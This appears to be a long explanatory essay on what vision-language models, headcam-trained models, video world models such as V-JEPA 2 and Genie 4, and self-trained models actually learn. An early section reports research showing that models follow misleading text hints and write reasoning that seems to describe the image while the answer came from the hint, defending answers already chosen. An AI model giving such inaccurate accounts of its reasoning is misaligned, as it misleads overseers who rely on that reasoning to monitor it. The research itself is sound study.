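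Geometry may be unusually suited to this, because a model can check its reading of one angle against the others. Reasoning helps less with recognising an instrument by its sound. This difference would reconcile the two results, but neither study tested it.

Training on images can also make a model less reliable. Models that Chung and colleagues classed as fine-tuned on images and text gave less consistent answers when the researchers rotated a diagram or relabelled its points, probably because the models had overfitted to familiar diagrams. Models trained by reinforcement learning with images gave more consistent answers. However, the researchers compared models released by other groups, which differ in much more than the training method, and the image data available for fine-tuning was relatively easy. The harm may come more from poor data than from the use of images.

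### When the words outweigh the picture

A model may also answer a question about a picture largely from the surrounding text. For example, it may answer that a glass shattered, because that is the usual story, even though the photograph shows the glass intact.

Many benchmarks can't detect this, because their questions contain enough information to guess the answer. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models often failed to use the image and relied on redundant wording instead. Chung and colleagues deleted from each question any fact that the diagram also showed, so that a model had to use the diagram.

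Sánchez Villegas and colleagues ran a more direct test with mathematics problems that appeared entirely inside an image. They kept only problems that a model usually solved, then added a misleading sentence in text, for instance that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. The effect of the hint is

P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

estimated from ten answers under each condition. Most kinds of hint moved all four models tested towards the wrong answer, although the image held everything they needed. The exception was a subtle hint, written as a line of output from a debugging program.

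This is only partial evidence that models neglect images. When the researchers drew the hints into the image, most had about the same effect as they did in text. The models may follow suggestions wherever they appear, which would still make their answers about images unreliable but wouldn't show that they favor text.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what its answer was based on. The researchers gave that reasoning to another model and asked whether the answer had come mainly from the text or from the image. The other model was least accurate when judging models trained to reason at length, because they included the hint from the text in fluent explanations that seemed to describe the diagram. Across 18 models, the researchers also found that a model often settled on its final answer before its written reasoning began or within the first few steps, so much of the remaining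 reasoning defended that answer.

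## What can recordings of everyday life and sensor readings teach a model?

Most training pictures come from the web, and people's choices about what to capture and post distort what a model learns from them. Suppose that 60 of every 100 falling glasses break and the other 40 bounce, and that people post videos of one in ten breakages but only one in a hundred bounces. They then post 6 breakages for every 0.4 bounces, so 94 percent of the videos show a glass breaking. Collecting more videos from the same source won't correct this bias.

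A camera that runs on a schedule, or a thermometer that logs a reading every minute, avoids most of this selection, but it takes a long time to catch anything rare. If something happens λ times an hour on average, the chance of recording it at least once in T hours is

1 − e^(−λT)

Researchers have trained models on video collections of 61 and 868 hours. If a glass falls once in every 300 hours at home, the shorter collection has only an 18 percent chance of including a fall, and the longer one would include about three. Most of the remaining footage shows the same few rooms.

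Recordings also leave out whatever the instrument can't sense. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* points out that a camera on an infant's head records what is in view but not which part the infant is attending to.

### Sixty-one hours with one child

SAYCam is a collection of video from cameras worn by three young children. Their families recorded about two hours a week, and the researchers encouraged them to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025).

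In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from one of these children, made when he was between 6 and 25 months old. The recordings cover about 1 percent of his waking hours and provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

They used contrastive training. One network turns a frame into a vector and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two vectors more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. For a frame with vector v and its matching utterance with vector u, the loss is

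L = −log [ exp(v · u / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v · uⱼ / τ) ]

The sum covers every utterance in the current batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If τ = 0.07 and a frame has a similarity of 0.5 to the correct utterance and 0.3 and 0.1 to the other two, the correct utterance gets a probability of 94 percent. A second loss does the same for matching utterances to frames. Training uses no labels for which objects exist or which words are nouns.

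The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames, one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time across 22 concepts such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs", where guessing would score 25 percent. A version trained with the utterances shuffled scored 26.7 percent, so the model had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on the same frames.

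The model did much worse on unfamiliar pictures. On photographs of single objects against a white background, it scored 34.7 percent across 64 concepts, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent. It also failed to learn some common words. For example, it linked "hand" to sand because adults mostly said the word while the child was playing with sand. Vong and colleagues also expect verbs to be harder to learn from still frames.

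### More children and more hours

*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) repeated the experiment with automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of recordings from all three children. A new test covered 41 concepts and used frames from the videos of the child each model was trained on. The models scored 51, 49 and 43 percent, so the original result wasn't peculiar to one child. They scored lower on frames from the other children's homes.

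The original test frames came from the same videos as the training frames. When Vong and Lake trained a model on other videos from the first child, it scored 57.1 percent on the original test, about the same as a model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos (56.9 percent). The first result therefore didn't depend on memorising particular footage.

Training on about 3.5 times as much data from the same child as in the original study raised the score only modestly, to 63.2 percent. The extra videos show much the same home, so they may add little. The score may also be close to the highest achievable on this test, since some of the test's concepts, such as "floor", are hard even for CLIP.

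Vong and Lake suggest that the number of moments when words match the view matters most. The first child's data had 9,320 well-matched pairs, the others had 3,514 and 3,223, and the models' scores followed the same order. Three children are too few to establish this, and the order doesn't hold for objects on white backgrounds, where the model with the fewest well-matched pairs scored 30 percent and the one with slightly more scored 28 percent.

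Such moments are rare in other homes too. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to compare speech with video in the homes of 19 children. On average, only 12.64 percent of utterances closely matched anything on camera. Adults talked to each other, or about things that weren't there, such as the cows they would see in Ohio. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people could sometimes match an utterance to a frame that CLIP had scored as a poor match.

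In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects learning by training the same two types of model on four kinds of data of roughly equal size, including BabyView, an 863-hour collection of child headcam video. The match score in the table compares true pairs of words and images with shuffled pairs, and runs from 0 (no difference) to 1. The last two columns give accuracy on a test of words and grammar, where guessing scores 50 percent.

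| Training data | Match score | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child headcams | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adult headcams | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photos | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that current methods depend on closely matched words and pictures. To test this, they shuffled the captions of the photos. The contrastive model's score fell as more captions were wrong, and it dropped to chance when all of them were. With three-quarters of the captions shuffled, it still scored 61.2 percent, well above the score for child headcams, so mismatched speech is probably not the only problem. Headcam video is also blurry and shows few places, and the utterances average 5 words, compared with 10 for the captions.

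Training on child video and speech together didn't improve the models' language skills either. Afterward, one text encoder's score on text-only tests had fallen from 72.4 to 71.4, and the other's from 58.8 to 54.6. This is evidence that everyday video doesn't broaden what a model gets right in text, at least for small models and current methods.

### Learning in order

Vong and colleagues trained their model on shuffled data, going through it up to 400 times, whereas a child lives through each day once. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that such repetition undermines any conclusions about children. This difference also matters for AI, because a system that learns from a live camera gets its data in order.

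In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same child's video in the order it was recorded. The original method scored 27.5 percent after one pass, barely above chance, compared with 57.3 percent when it could shuffle and repeat the data. Their own method scored 43.4 percent. It divides the stream into events of about three minutes, stores some of them, and mixes them with new material.

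That is a single pass only in a loose sense, because the video memory could hold 60 percent of the stream. When the researchers cut the memory to 12 percent, the score fell to 38.5 percent. *Objects Before Words* (2026) makes better use of each frame by picking out objects and following them across frames before linking them to speech. This added 2.6 points to the original model's accuracy in a shuffled setting.

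### What the same video teaches without words

Models learn much more about space and motion than about words from child headcam video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of BabyView video with no speech. The model gets one full frame and a tenth of a second frame, recorded a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the model uses the visible patches of the second mainly to work out how things have moved.

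The researchers then extracted skills they had never trained directly. To find the edges of an object, they shifted one small patch of it in the input and checked which other pixels the model moved with it. To compare distances, they gave the model views from two positions, and it correctly picked the farther of two points more than 90 percent of the time. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

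The model also scored close to 100 percent on most parts of a test in which a hand moves objects. That test is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is. The test also doesn't cover hidden objects or differences in weight.

The contrast with word learning probably comes from how often the evidence appears. Almost every pair of frames shows something about depth or motion, but only about one utterance in eight matches what is in view. Everyday recordings are therefore a good source for learning constant regularities but a poor one for learning about events that happen once a month.

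### Does the eye take in more than a language model reads?

In 2024, Yann LeCun used a rough calculation to argue that text is too small a source of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them and each carries 10 bytes a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model at the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 2 bytes per token. The child had received more than 50 times as much data.

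The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. LeCun later used 1 byte a second for each fibre and a larger training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens at 3 bytes each. Both totals are then about 10¹⁴ bytes, so a small child gets about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text, rather than more.

Raw volume is also a poor measure of useful information, because neighbouring video frames largely repeat each other. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather at least 1 gigabit a second. Their estimates for several demanding tasks are similar, including 10 bits a second for typing and 11.8 for solving a Rubik's cube in competition, as Clark recounts in *Import AI 384*. At 10 bits a second, everything a child does in 16,000 waking hours comes to about 72 megabytes.

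But the rest of the visual data may still be useful for learning, because the estimate measures how quickly people choose between actions, not how much experience they need to choose well. Someone who catches a falling glass makes one quick decision that relies on years of watching things move. We can't tell from either number how much a model would gain from more video. Experiments like those with headcams are better evidence because they measure accuracy after training.

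Text is filtered in a similar way, because people write down only what seems worth telling. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months but became a successful author. Her case shows that a person can learn a great deal about the world without most of the data LeCun counted, although she still had touch and could act on her surroundings.

### Weather records and wristbands

Instruments can measure things that nobody sees or describes, such as air pressure high above an ocean. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma et al., 2025) introduced Aurora, a model trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. Fine-tuned versions forecast air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone paths and finer-scale weather, and outperformed existing operational forecasts on most of the paper's measures.

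This is real transfer, since pollution and waves are different quantities from those in ordinary weather records. But wind carries pollution and raises waves, so a model that has learned how air moves has already learned much of what it needs to predict both. Much of Aurora's data comes from physics simulations, or from records that use a simulation to fill gaps between readings, so the model can also learn the simulations' errors.

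In *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024), Google researchers trained a model on up to 40 million hours of heart rate, skin temperature, movement and other readings from the wearable devices of more than 165,000 people. The model learned to fill in missing readings and helped to recognise what kind of exercise someone was doing. These skills are likewise limited to what a wristband's readings reflect.

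These results show that instrument data can extend a model's abilities to related quantities that share the same causes. But neither model processes language, so the results don't show whether weather or heart-rate data would make a general model more accurate about other subjects.

### Watching and acting

All of these models learned from data that somebody else had recorded. In the essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that adding more kinds of recorded data won't produce general intelligence. He points out that people can play Othello entirely with symbols on paper but can't repair a car or untie a knot that way. He thinks researchers should start from interaction with an environment and let the ability to handle images and words develop from it.

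Research on infants gives this view some support. Infants keep moving to get views that help with what they are doing. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes an eye-tracking study in which infants who heard an object's name during play tended to look at one object instead of exploring many. Vong and colleagues accept that their model benefited indirectly from the child's actions and attention, which determined what the camera recorded. Lin and colleagues include linking language to action among the advances they think models need.

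There is also a statistical reason why acting can teach what watching can't. Consider again the homes where mats lie only under tables with plastic cups. A model could work out what a mat does from video alone by treating each material c separately:

P(break | do(mat)) = Σ_c P(break | mat, c) P(c)

This works if the material is the only thing that distorts the comparison, the camera shows the material, and objects of every material land on mats often enough. If no glass lands on a mat in the footage, the term for glass on mats can't be estimated, however long the footage is. Dropping ten glasses onto a mat gives a rough estimate in a few minutes.

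Recordings contain other people's experiments. When a toddler keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair, for example, a headcam captures the result. But the camera doesn't record which movements the toddler intended. The toddler also chooses experiments to satisfy their own curiosity, and a model that is wrong about glasses on mats can't choose the trial that would expose its error.

Spiegel's argument is weaker as a claim about prediction than as a claim about general intelligence. Aw and colleagues' model learned about depth and the motion of objects without moving anything itself, and Aurora forecasts cyclones, which nobody can experiment on. None of the headcam studies compares a model that chose its own experience with one that passively received the same amount of experience, so they can't show how much of the gap between models and children comes from the models' lack of action.

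## Do models trained on video learn how the physical world works?

Aw and colleagues' headcam model learned about depth and motion from 868 hours of video. Developers now train larger models on more than a thousand times as much, and the best of these can generate a realistic clip of a glass falling off a table. To do this, a model has to learn what falling glasses look like. To predict what happens to a heavier glass, or to one that falls faster than any in the training videos, it needs a rule that still holds when weight and speed change.

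### Predicting the next frames

A video generator learns to continue real footage from the start of a clip, often with a written description, and training penalises its errors in the frames that follow. Many generators, including Tong and colleagues' model, turn noise into pictures. Interactive generators produce one frame at a time so that a user can steer the video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) makes 24 frames a second and takes into account up to a minute of earlier video, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*.

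The penalty covers the whole picture, so large areas count for more than small ones, even when the small ones are more important. In a frame 256 pixels square, a glass 20 pixels across fills about 0.6 percent of the picture. A curtain stirring in the window might fill a third, so errors in the curtain would count more than 50 times as much. The model has to draw every fold of the curtain, although nobody could predict them.

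A video generator can ignore anything that doesn't affect what is visible. The weight of a glass, for example, is relevant only where it changes the pixels. An interactive model with a minute of memory also can't use what it showed two minutes ago.

### Predicting a summary of the frames

Yann LeCun has long favoured a different method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model predicts the representation of the missing part of a video and never draws it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one at Meta as follows:

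1. They cut each clip into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and hid some of them.
2. An encoder turned the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, received those vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimated a vector for each hidden block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processed the full clip and supplied the correct vectors.

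The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

L = ‖P(E(x), positions) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its copy and P is the predictor. An encoder that gave every clip the same vector would bring this loss to zero without learning anything, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, the researchers didn't train Ē directly but set its weights to a running average of the encoder's earlier weights.

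This loss favors an encoder that leaves out whatever the predictor can't predict. In an example from Assran and colleagues, the encoder omits the exact position of each blade of grass in a field but keeps the path of a moving object. The loss rewards only predictability, although the survey *World Models* (2026) says such a model learns which aspects of the future are both predictable and relevant. The encoder may therefore discard a slight wobble that determines whether a glass tips over, because the wobble is hard to predict.

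### Renderers, simulators and planners

Both kinds of model are called "world models", as are several others. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, proposes sorting them by which part of a loop they output. In this loop, an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent gets a partial view of the new state. A renderer outputs the view, as pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs the state itself, including shapes, positions and physical properties that a program can compute with. A planner outputs actions.

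Genie 3 is a renderer in this scheme. V-JEPA 2 is harder to classify because it predicts a kind of state, but the numbers that make up that state aren't guaranteed to represent geometry.

World Labs considers simulators the most important of the three, since a good one could supply both pictures and the consequences of actions. It also sells software for making simulated environments, so it has an interest in that view. In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), the company reports its own early results, in which robots trained entirely in its simulations learned complex tasks and then worked for hours on real hardware. The simulations also drew on real-world data, because the engineers first captured the robot, the objects and demonstrations of each task. They then varied the physics and the layout, a kind of change that ordinary footage lacks.

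### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. On a test of recognising motions, a classifier trained on its representations scored 77.3 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for DINOv2, which learned from still images. The two models had different training data, so the gap isn't purely an effect of video. In a smaller version of V-JEPA 2, increasing the training data alone from 2 million to 22 million clips and images raised the average score across six tasks by only one point.

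Another test measured how well the model could predict people's actions in kitchens. The model was given a clip that ended one second before an action began, and it made five guesses from 3,568 possible actions. The correct action was among the five 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6 percent for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

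None of this requires information about what actions do. To add it, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by hand. The recordings also gave the position of the robot's hand and gripper for each frame. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next representation from the current one and the arm's movement.

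To use it, the researchers gave the robot a photograph of the goal. A planner then searched for a movement in ten rounds of 800 candidates, much as in Tong and colleagues' navigation tests, but compared representations instead of frames. The robot made the chosen movement, took a new picture and planned again, taking about 16 seconds per action.

The tests took place in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. The comparison system, Octo, learned to imitate recorded robot movements directly.

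| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 attempts per task, a rate of 65 percent could easily be off by ten points or more. The result is still good evidence that a model can get most of its knowledge from video and then learn the effects of its own movements from a little data. Tong and colleagues' navigation tests also supported this conclusion.

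The tasks are a weaker test of whether the model learned physical laws, because they mostly depend on where things are and how the arm moves. The robot also took a new camera image after each movement, so it could correct its mistakes before they added up. The researchers helped too, by manually trying several camera positions until one worked and by supplying photographs of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks.

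The V-JEPA 2 paper compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of footage and fine-tuned on robot data, using the same kind of planner for both. Cosmos needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with a cup and 50 percent with a box in the same laboratory. But because Cosmos was so slow, its planner tried only 80 candidate movements per round, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC. The comparison therefore shows that V-JEPA 2-AC is more practical for planning, but doesn't establish which model has learned more physics.

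### Planning further ahead

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions get worse with every step into the future, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Researchers at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found, worked with universities on a possible remedy. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPA models, each of which predicts twice as far ahead as the one below and has its own, more abstract representation. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the target for the level below. This repeats down to the lowest level, which chooses the movements.

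In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 percent of the time with one level and 73 percent with three, which also used less computation. With four levels, it succeeded 63 percent of the time. Giving each level its own representation and splitting the route into stages both seem to matter. A version with the same levels in time but a single shared representation succeeded little more than half as often as the three-level model. A version that used an abstract representation to judge plans, but didn't split the route into stages, never succeeded more than about 31 percent of the time.

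The researchers used probes to test what information each level kept. The position of the robot's body was readable at every level, but the pose of its legs became harder to read at higher levels. In another simulation, a second dot moved about and sometimes jumped to a random place, and information about it gradually faded at the higher levels. The levels differed in this way only where some features changed at least about twice as fast as others, and they barely differed in the simulations of handling objects.

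The higher levels lose the dot because it is unpredictable. That did no harm here, because the dot had nothing to do with the task, but unpredictable things can matter. A robot carrying hot water through a kitchen should plan for a toddler who might run through at any moment, even though the toddler is just as hard to predict as the dot.

A planner can also turn a model's rare errors into frequent bad choices. If a model wrongly expects 1 percent of bad plans to succeed, it will misjudge about eight of 800 mostly bad candidates, and the planner may choose one of those eight over a plan that would work. The model's average accuracy barely reflects this problem. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces H-JEPA's repeated refinement of plans with one round of proposals that stay close to recorded behaviour, which may limit the problem.

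Zhang and colleagues evaluated H-JEPA's plans on real robot footage, but no robot carried them out. The maze result therefore doesn't yet show that the method works with real objects.

### Genie 4 and the caption problem

Google DeepMind introduced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. A user describes a scene, moves through it, and can type changes to the weather or add characters while it runs. The model now also generates sound. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page mentions a few minutes of interaction, but when subscribers got access in November, Mynavi News (2026) put continuous use at about one minute.

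The company says that collisions and airflow have become more accurate in Genie 4, but its page gives no test scores. It also says that details can drift and objects don't always persist, especially in long sessions or after several complicated edits. Genie 4 therefore doesn't reliably keep the persistent state that *WorldFoundry* requires of a world model.

A video model may show an event because its prompt describes it, even if the model has not learned the physics involved. In one robot experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, writes a step-by-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 renders the scene with those steps as captions. If a caption reads "the robot lifts the glass", the video will probably show that, whether or not the grip would have held. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about a falling apple, which may fall because the model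 has learned how things fall or because the prompt mentioned it. In the second case, the video only shows what a language model expected, so a mistake that came from text could reappear as video and look like independent evidence.

### Two rules that fit the same videos

Even without captions, a model can correctly predict every video in a set while using the wrong rule. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) tests video generators on simple set-ups such as a pendulum, a rolling can and a bouncing ball. In one, a metal sphere hits an identical stationary sphere. If no energy is lost, the first sphere stops and the second moves off at the speed the first had.

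Suppose a model trains on thousands of such collisions, all between identical spheres, at speeds from 1 to 4 metres a second. It could learn to swap the speeds, so that the struck sphere always takes over the speed of the one that hit it. Or it could learn the law, which follows from the conservation of momentum and energy. For a sphere of mass m₁ moving at speed v towards a sphere of mass m₂ at rest, the speeds afterwards are

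u₁ = v (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

u₂ = 2 v m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

When the masses are equal, u₁ is 0 and u₂ is v, exactly as the swapping rule predicts.

| Collision | Swapping rule: u₁, u₂ | Law: u₁, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal masses, v = 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Equal masses, v = 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Moving sphere three times as heavy, v = 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Struck sphere three times as heavy, v = 2 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 |

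In the last row, the minus sign means that the moving sphere bounces back. The two rules have the same loss on every training video, and another million videos of identical spheres would not change that. A benchmark might not distinguish them either, since the swapping rule would score 95 percent if 95 of the benchmark's 100 collisions involved equal masses.

Telling the law and the swapping rule apart requires changing only the mass and measuring how much the prediction changes. When the moving sphere becomes three times as heavy, the law predicts that the struck sphere leaves 1 metre a second faster, while the swapping rule predicts no change. Even perfect accuracy on the original videos cannot replace this test.

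Video also doesn't always reveal mass, because a hollow steel sphere looks the same as a solid one. A model that had learned the law would still predict the first collision with a hollow sphere wrongly, but it could use the result to correct its estimate of the masses. If a sphere moving at 2 metres a second sends another off at 3, the equation for u₂ gives a mass ratio of 3 to 1, and the model can predict the next collision between them. A model that relies on the swapping rule would have to treat the unexpected result as noise, because the rule doesn't include mass.

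The same confusion can arise with orbits. For planets orbiting the Sun, the length of a year depends only on distance: T = a^1.5, with T in Earth years and a in multiples of Earth's distance. The formula fits all of the Sun's planets, but around a star four times as heavy, a year at the same distance would be half as long. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports a case of this, in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics to new physics tasks.

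### Outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models learn physical laws or shortcuts. They trained standard video generators on videos from a two-dimensional simulator in which plain shapes move according to known laws, such as inertia and the conservation of energy. According to their project page, using a simulator and leaving out textures gave them unlimited data, so a shortage of examples could not explain a failure.

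They tested the models on three kinds of new videos. The easiest had conditions within the range covered by the training videos. Another kind combined familiar elements in new ways. The hardest had conditions outside the training range.

The models generalised perfectly within the range of their training data, and they improved on new combinations as the researchers increased the scale of training. They failed outside that range, and Kang and colleagues conclude that scale alone isn't enough for such models to discover physical laws. The models seemed to imitate the closest training example, so one trained only on speeds up to 4 metres a second might slow a faster ball down to a speed in that range.

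When matching a new case to a similar training example, the models gave most weight to colour, followed by size, speed and shape. If all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, the models would tend to treat a blue ball as a square. Colour is one of the easiest things to match on screen, but it makes no difference to an object's path.

These were narrow models in a toy world, and it is reasonable to expect large models to do better in everyday scenes. A generator trained on a million hours of real footage has seen an enormous range of speeds and sizes, so fewer events fall outside that range, and the result for new combinations suggests that variety helps. There is less reason to expect the same improvement for interventions, because people often intervene to do something that hasn't been done before. And when a model copies the nearest example in an unfamiliar case, its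 video looks as smooth as any other, so viewers can't tell from the smoothness that the case is unfamiliar.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) also tested larger generators on real scenes, using a new benchmark called Physics-IQ. It found that their physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the finding is a reason not to judge Genie 4's physical understanding by how realistic its video looks.

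More recent work has moved towards the kind of test needed for the two spheres. *PhysResponse* (2026) uses controlled interventions to test the physics of video generators. But the field still lacks a shared measure. Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots, self-driving cars and drones. It found that the benchmarks were fragmented and that some of the groups that built them were also competing on them.

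## What happens when a system trains on its own output?

A video generator that has only seen identical spheres collide can still produce thousands of smooth clips in which a heavy sphere hits a light one. If a developer adds those clips to the next model's training data, the ones with wrong physics carry no label, so the model will learn from them as if they were real footage. The same problem arises with generated text, sound and code. Over many rounds, the errors may shrink, persist or grow, depending on what else is in the training data.

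### Why imitation doesn't improve a model

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor that learns only from examples its predecessor generated. Let Q(x) be the probability that the predecessor gives to an output x, and R(x) the probability that the successor gives it. The successor's penalty for each example is −log R(x), which can be split in two:

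−log R(x) = −log Q(x) + log [ Q(x) / R(x) ]

Averaging over examples drawn from Q gives

average penalty = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable the predecessor's output is, and training the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R and Q are identical. The successor with the lowest possible penalty is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor.

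Suppose that 60 percent of falling glasses break in reality, but 90 percent break in the predecessor's stories. A successor trained on those stories has an average penalty of 0.33 if it gives a falling glass a 90 percent chance of breaking, and 0.55 if it gives the true figure, so training pushes it away from the truth.

A system could still improve itself despite this result. A developer who filters the outputs by any test changes what the successor is trained to match. No real successor copies its predecessor perfectly, either, but the result gives no reason to expect the differences to be improvements.

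### Mixing in real data

Now let a share α of each round's training data come from the real world, with distribution P. If each model learns its mixture perfectly,

Q(t+1) = α(t) P + (1 − α(t)) Q(t)

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q(t+1) − P = (1 − α(t)) (Q(t) − P)

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. After T rounds, the share of the initial error that is left is

β(T) = (1 − α(0)) × (1 − α(1)) × … × (1 − α(T − 1))

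If real data makes up 10 percent of the training data in every generation, β(10) is 0.9¹⁰, so about 35 percent of the original error remains after ten generations. The model that initially gave glasses a 90 percent chance of breaking, 30 points too high, would then be about 10 points too high.

The share of real data can also fall from round to round. If α(t) = 1/(t + 2), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Most terms cancel in their product, leaving 1/(T + 1). If α(t) = 1/(t + 2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is (T + 2) / (2T + 2), which approaches one half.

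| Share of real data | In round 10 | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% | 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2) | 9% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 0.8% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

The last two shares of real data both fall towards zero, but only one of them removes the error. The error disappears only if the shares add up to infinity over unlimited rounds. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65. Zenil and colleagues use this to correct the claim that each round needs a fixed minimum share of real data.

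The real data in each round can be new or reused. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that get fresh real samples every round. *SIGMA* (2026) studies language models whose share of real data comes from a fixed collection of 1,000 short texts. With a fixed collection, P is only the distribution in that collection, so the models converge on what it contains. Fresh data has a similar limit if people chose what to record, as with the posted videos of falling glasses.

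### How variety disappears

The calculation so far assumes unlimited examples. With a finite number, chance adds errors of its own. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as

V = 1 − Σ q²

where the sum runs over the probabilities q of all possible outcomes. V is zero when one outcome has all the probability. Suppose a model writes N stories and its successor adopts the frequencies in those stories exactly. Random sampling gives each frequency a variance of q(1 − q)/N, which raises the expected sum of squares by V/N. On average, then,

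new V = (1 − 1/N) V

If the glass breaks 60 percent of the time at the start, V is 0.48. With 100 stories per round and no real data, V falls to about 0.18 on average after 100 rounds. Eventually every story has the same ending. In 60 percent of such experiments the glass always breaks, and in the other 40 percent it never does.

Rare outcomes disappear first. An event with a 1 percent probability has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 stories. Once it is missing, no later model in the series can bring it back.

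Enough real data can restore it. In this simple model, the error from both sources vanishes if the shares of real data, α, add up to infinity over the rounds and the number of real examples per round, N × α, keeps growing. A developer can therefore safely reduce the share of real data while increasing its amount, for instance by using (t + 2)² examples in round t, of which t + 2 are real.

### Real data in only one domain

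These formulas treat the world as one distribution. Splitting it into two domains gives an illustration that goes beyond Zenil and colleagues' result. Suppose a model makes errors about falling kitchenware and about failing freezers, and that the developer adds real video of kitchens but no real data on freezers. If the model learns about the two separately, the errors follow

kitchen error(t+1) = (1 − α) × kitchen error(t)

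freezer error(t+1) = freezer error(t)

After ten rounds with 10 percent kitchen video, 35 percent of the kitchen error remains. The freezer error hasn't changed, and it is still the same a thousand rounds later. If a test weights the two errors equally and they started out the same size, the average falls by a third in those ten rounds, so the developer might think the model is becoming more accurate in general.

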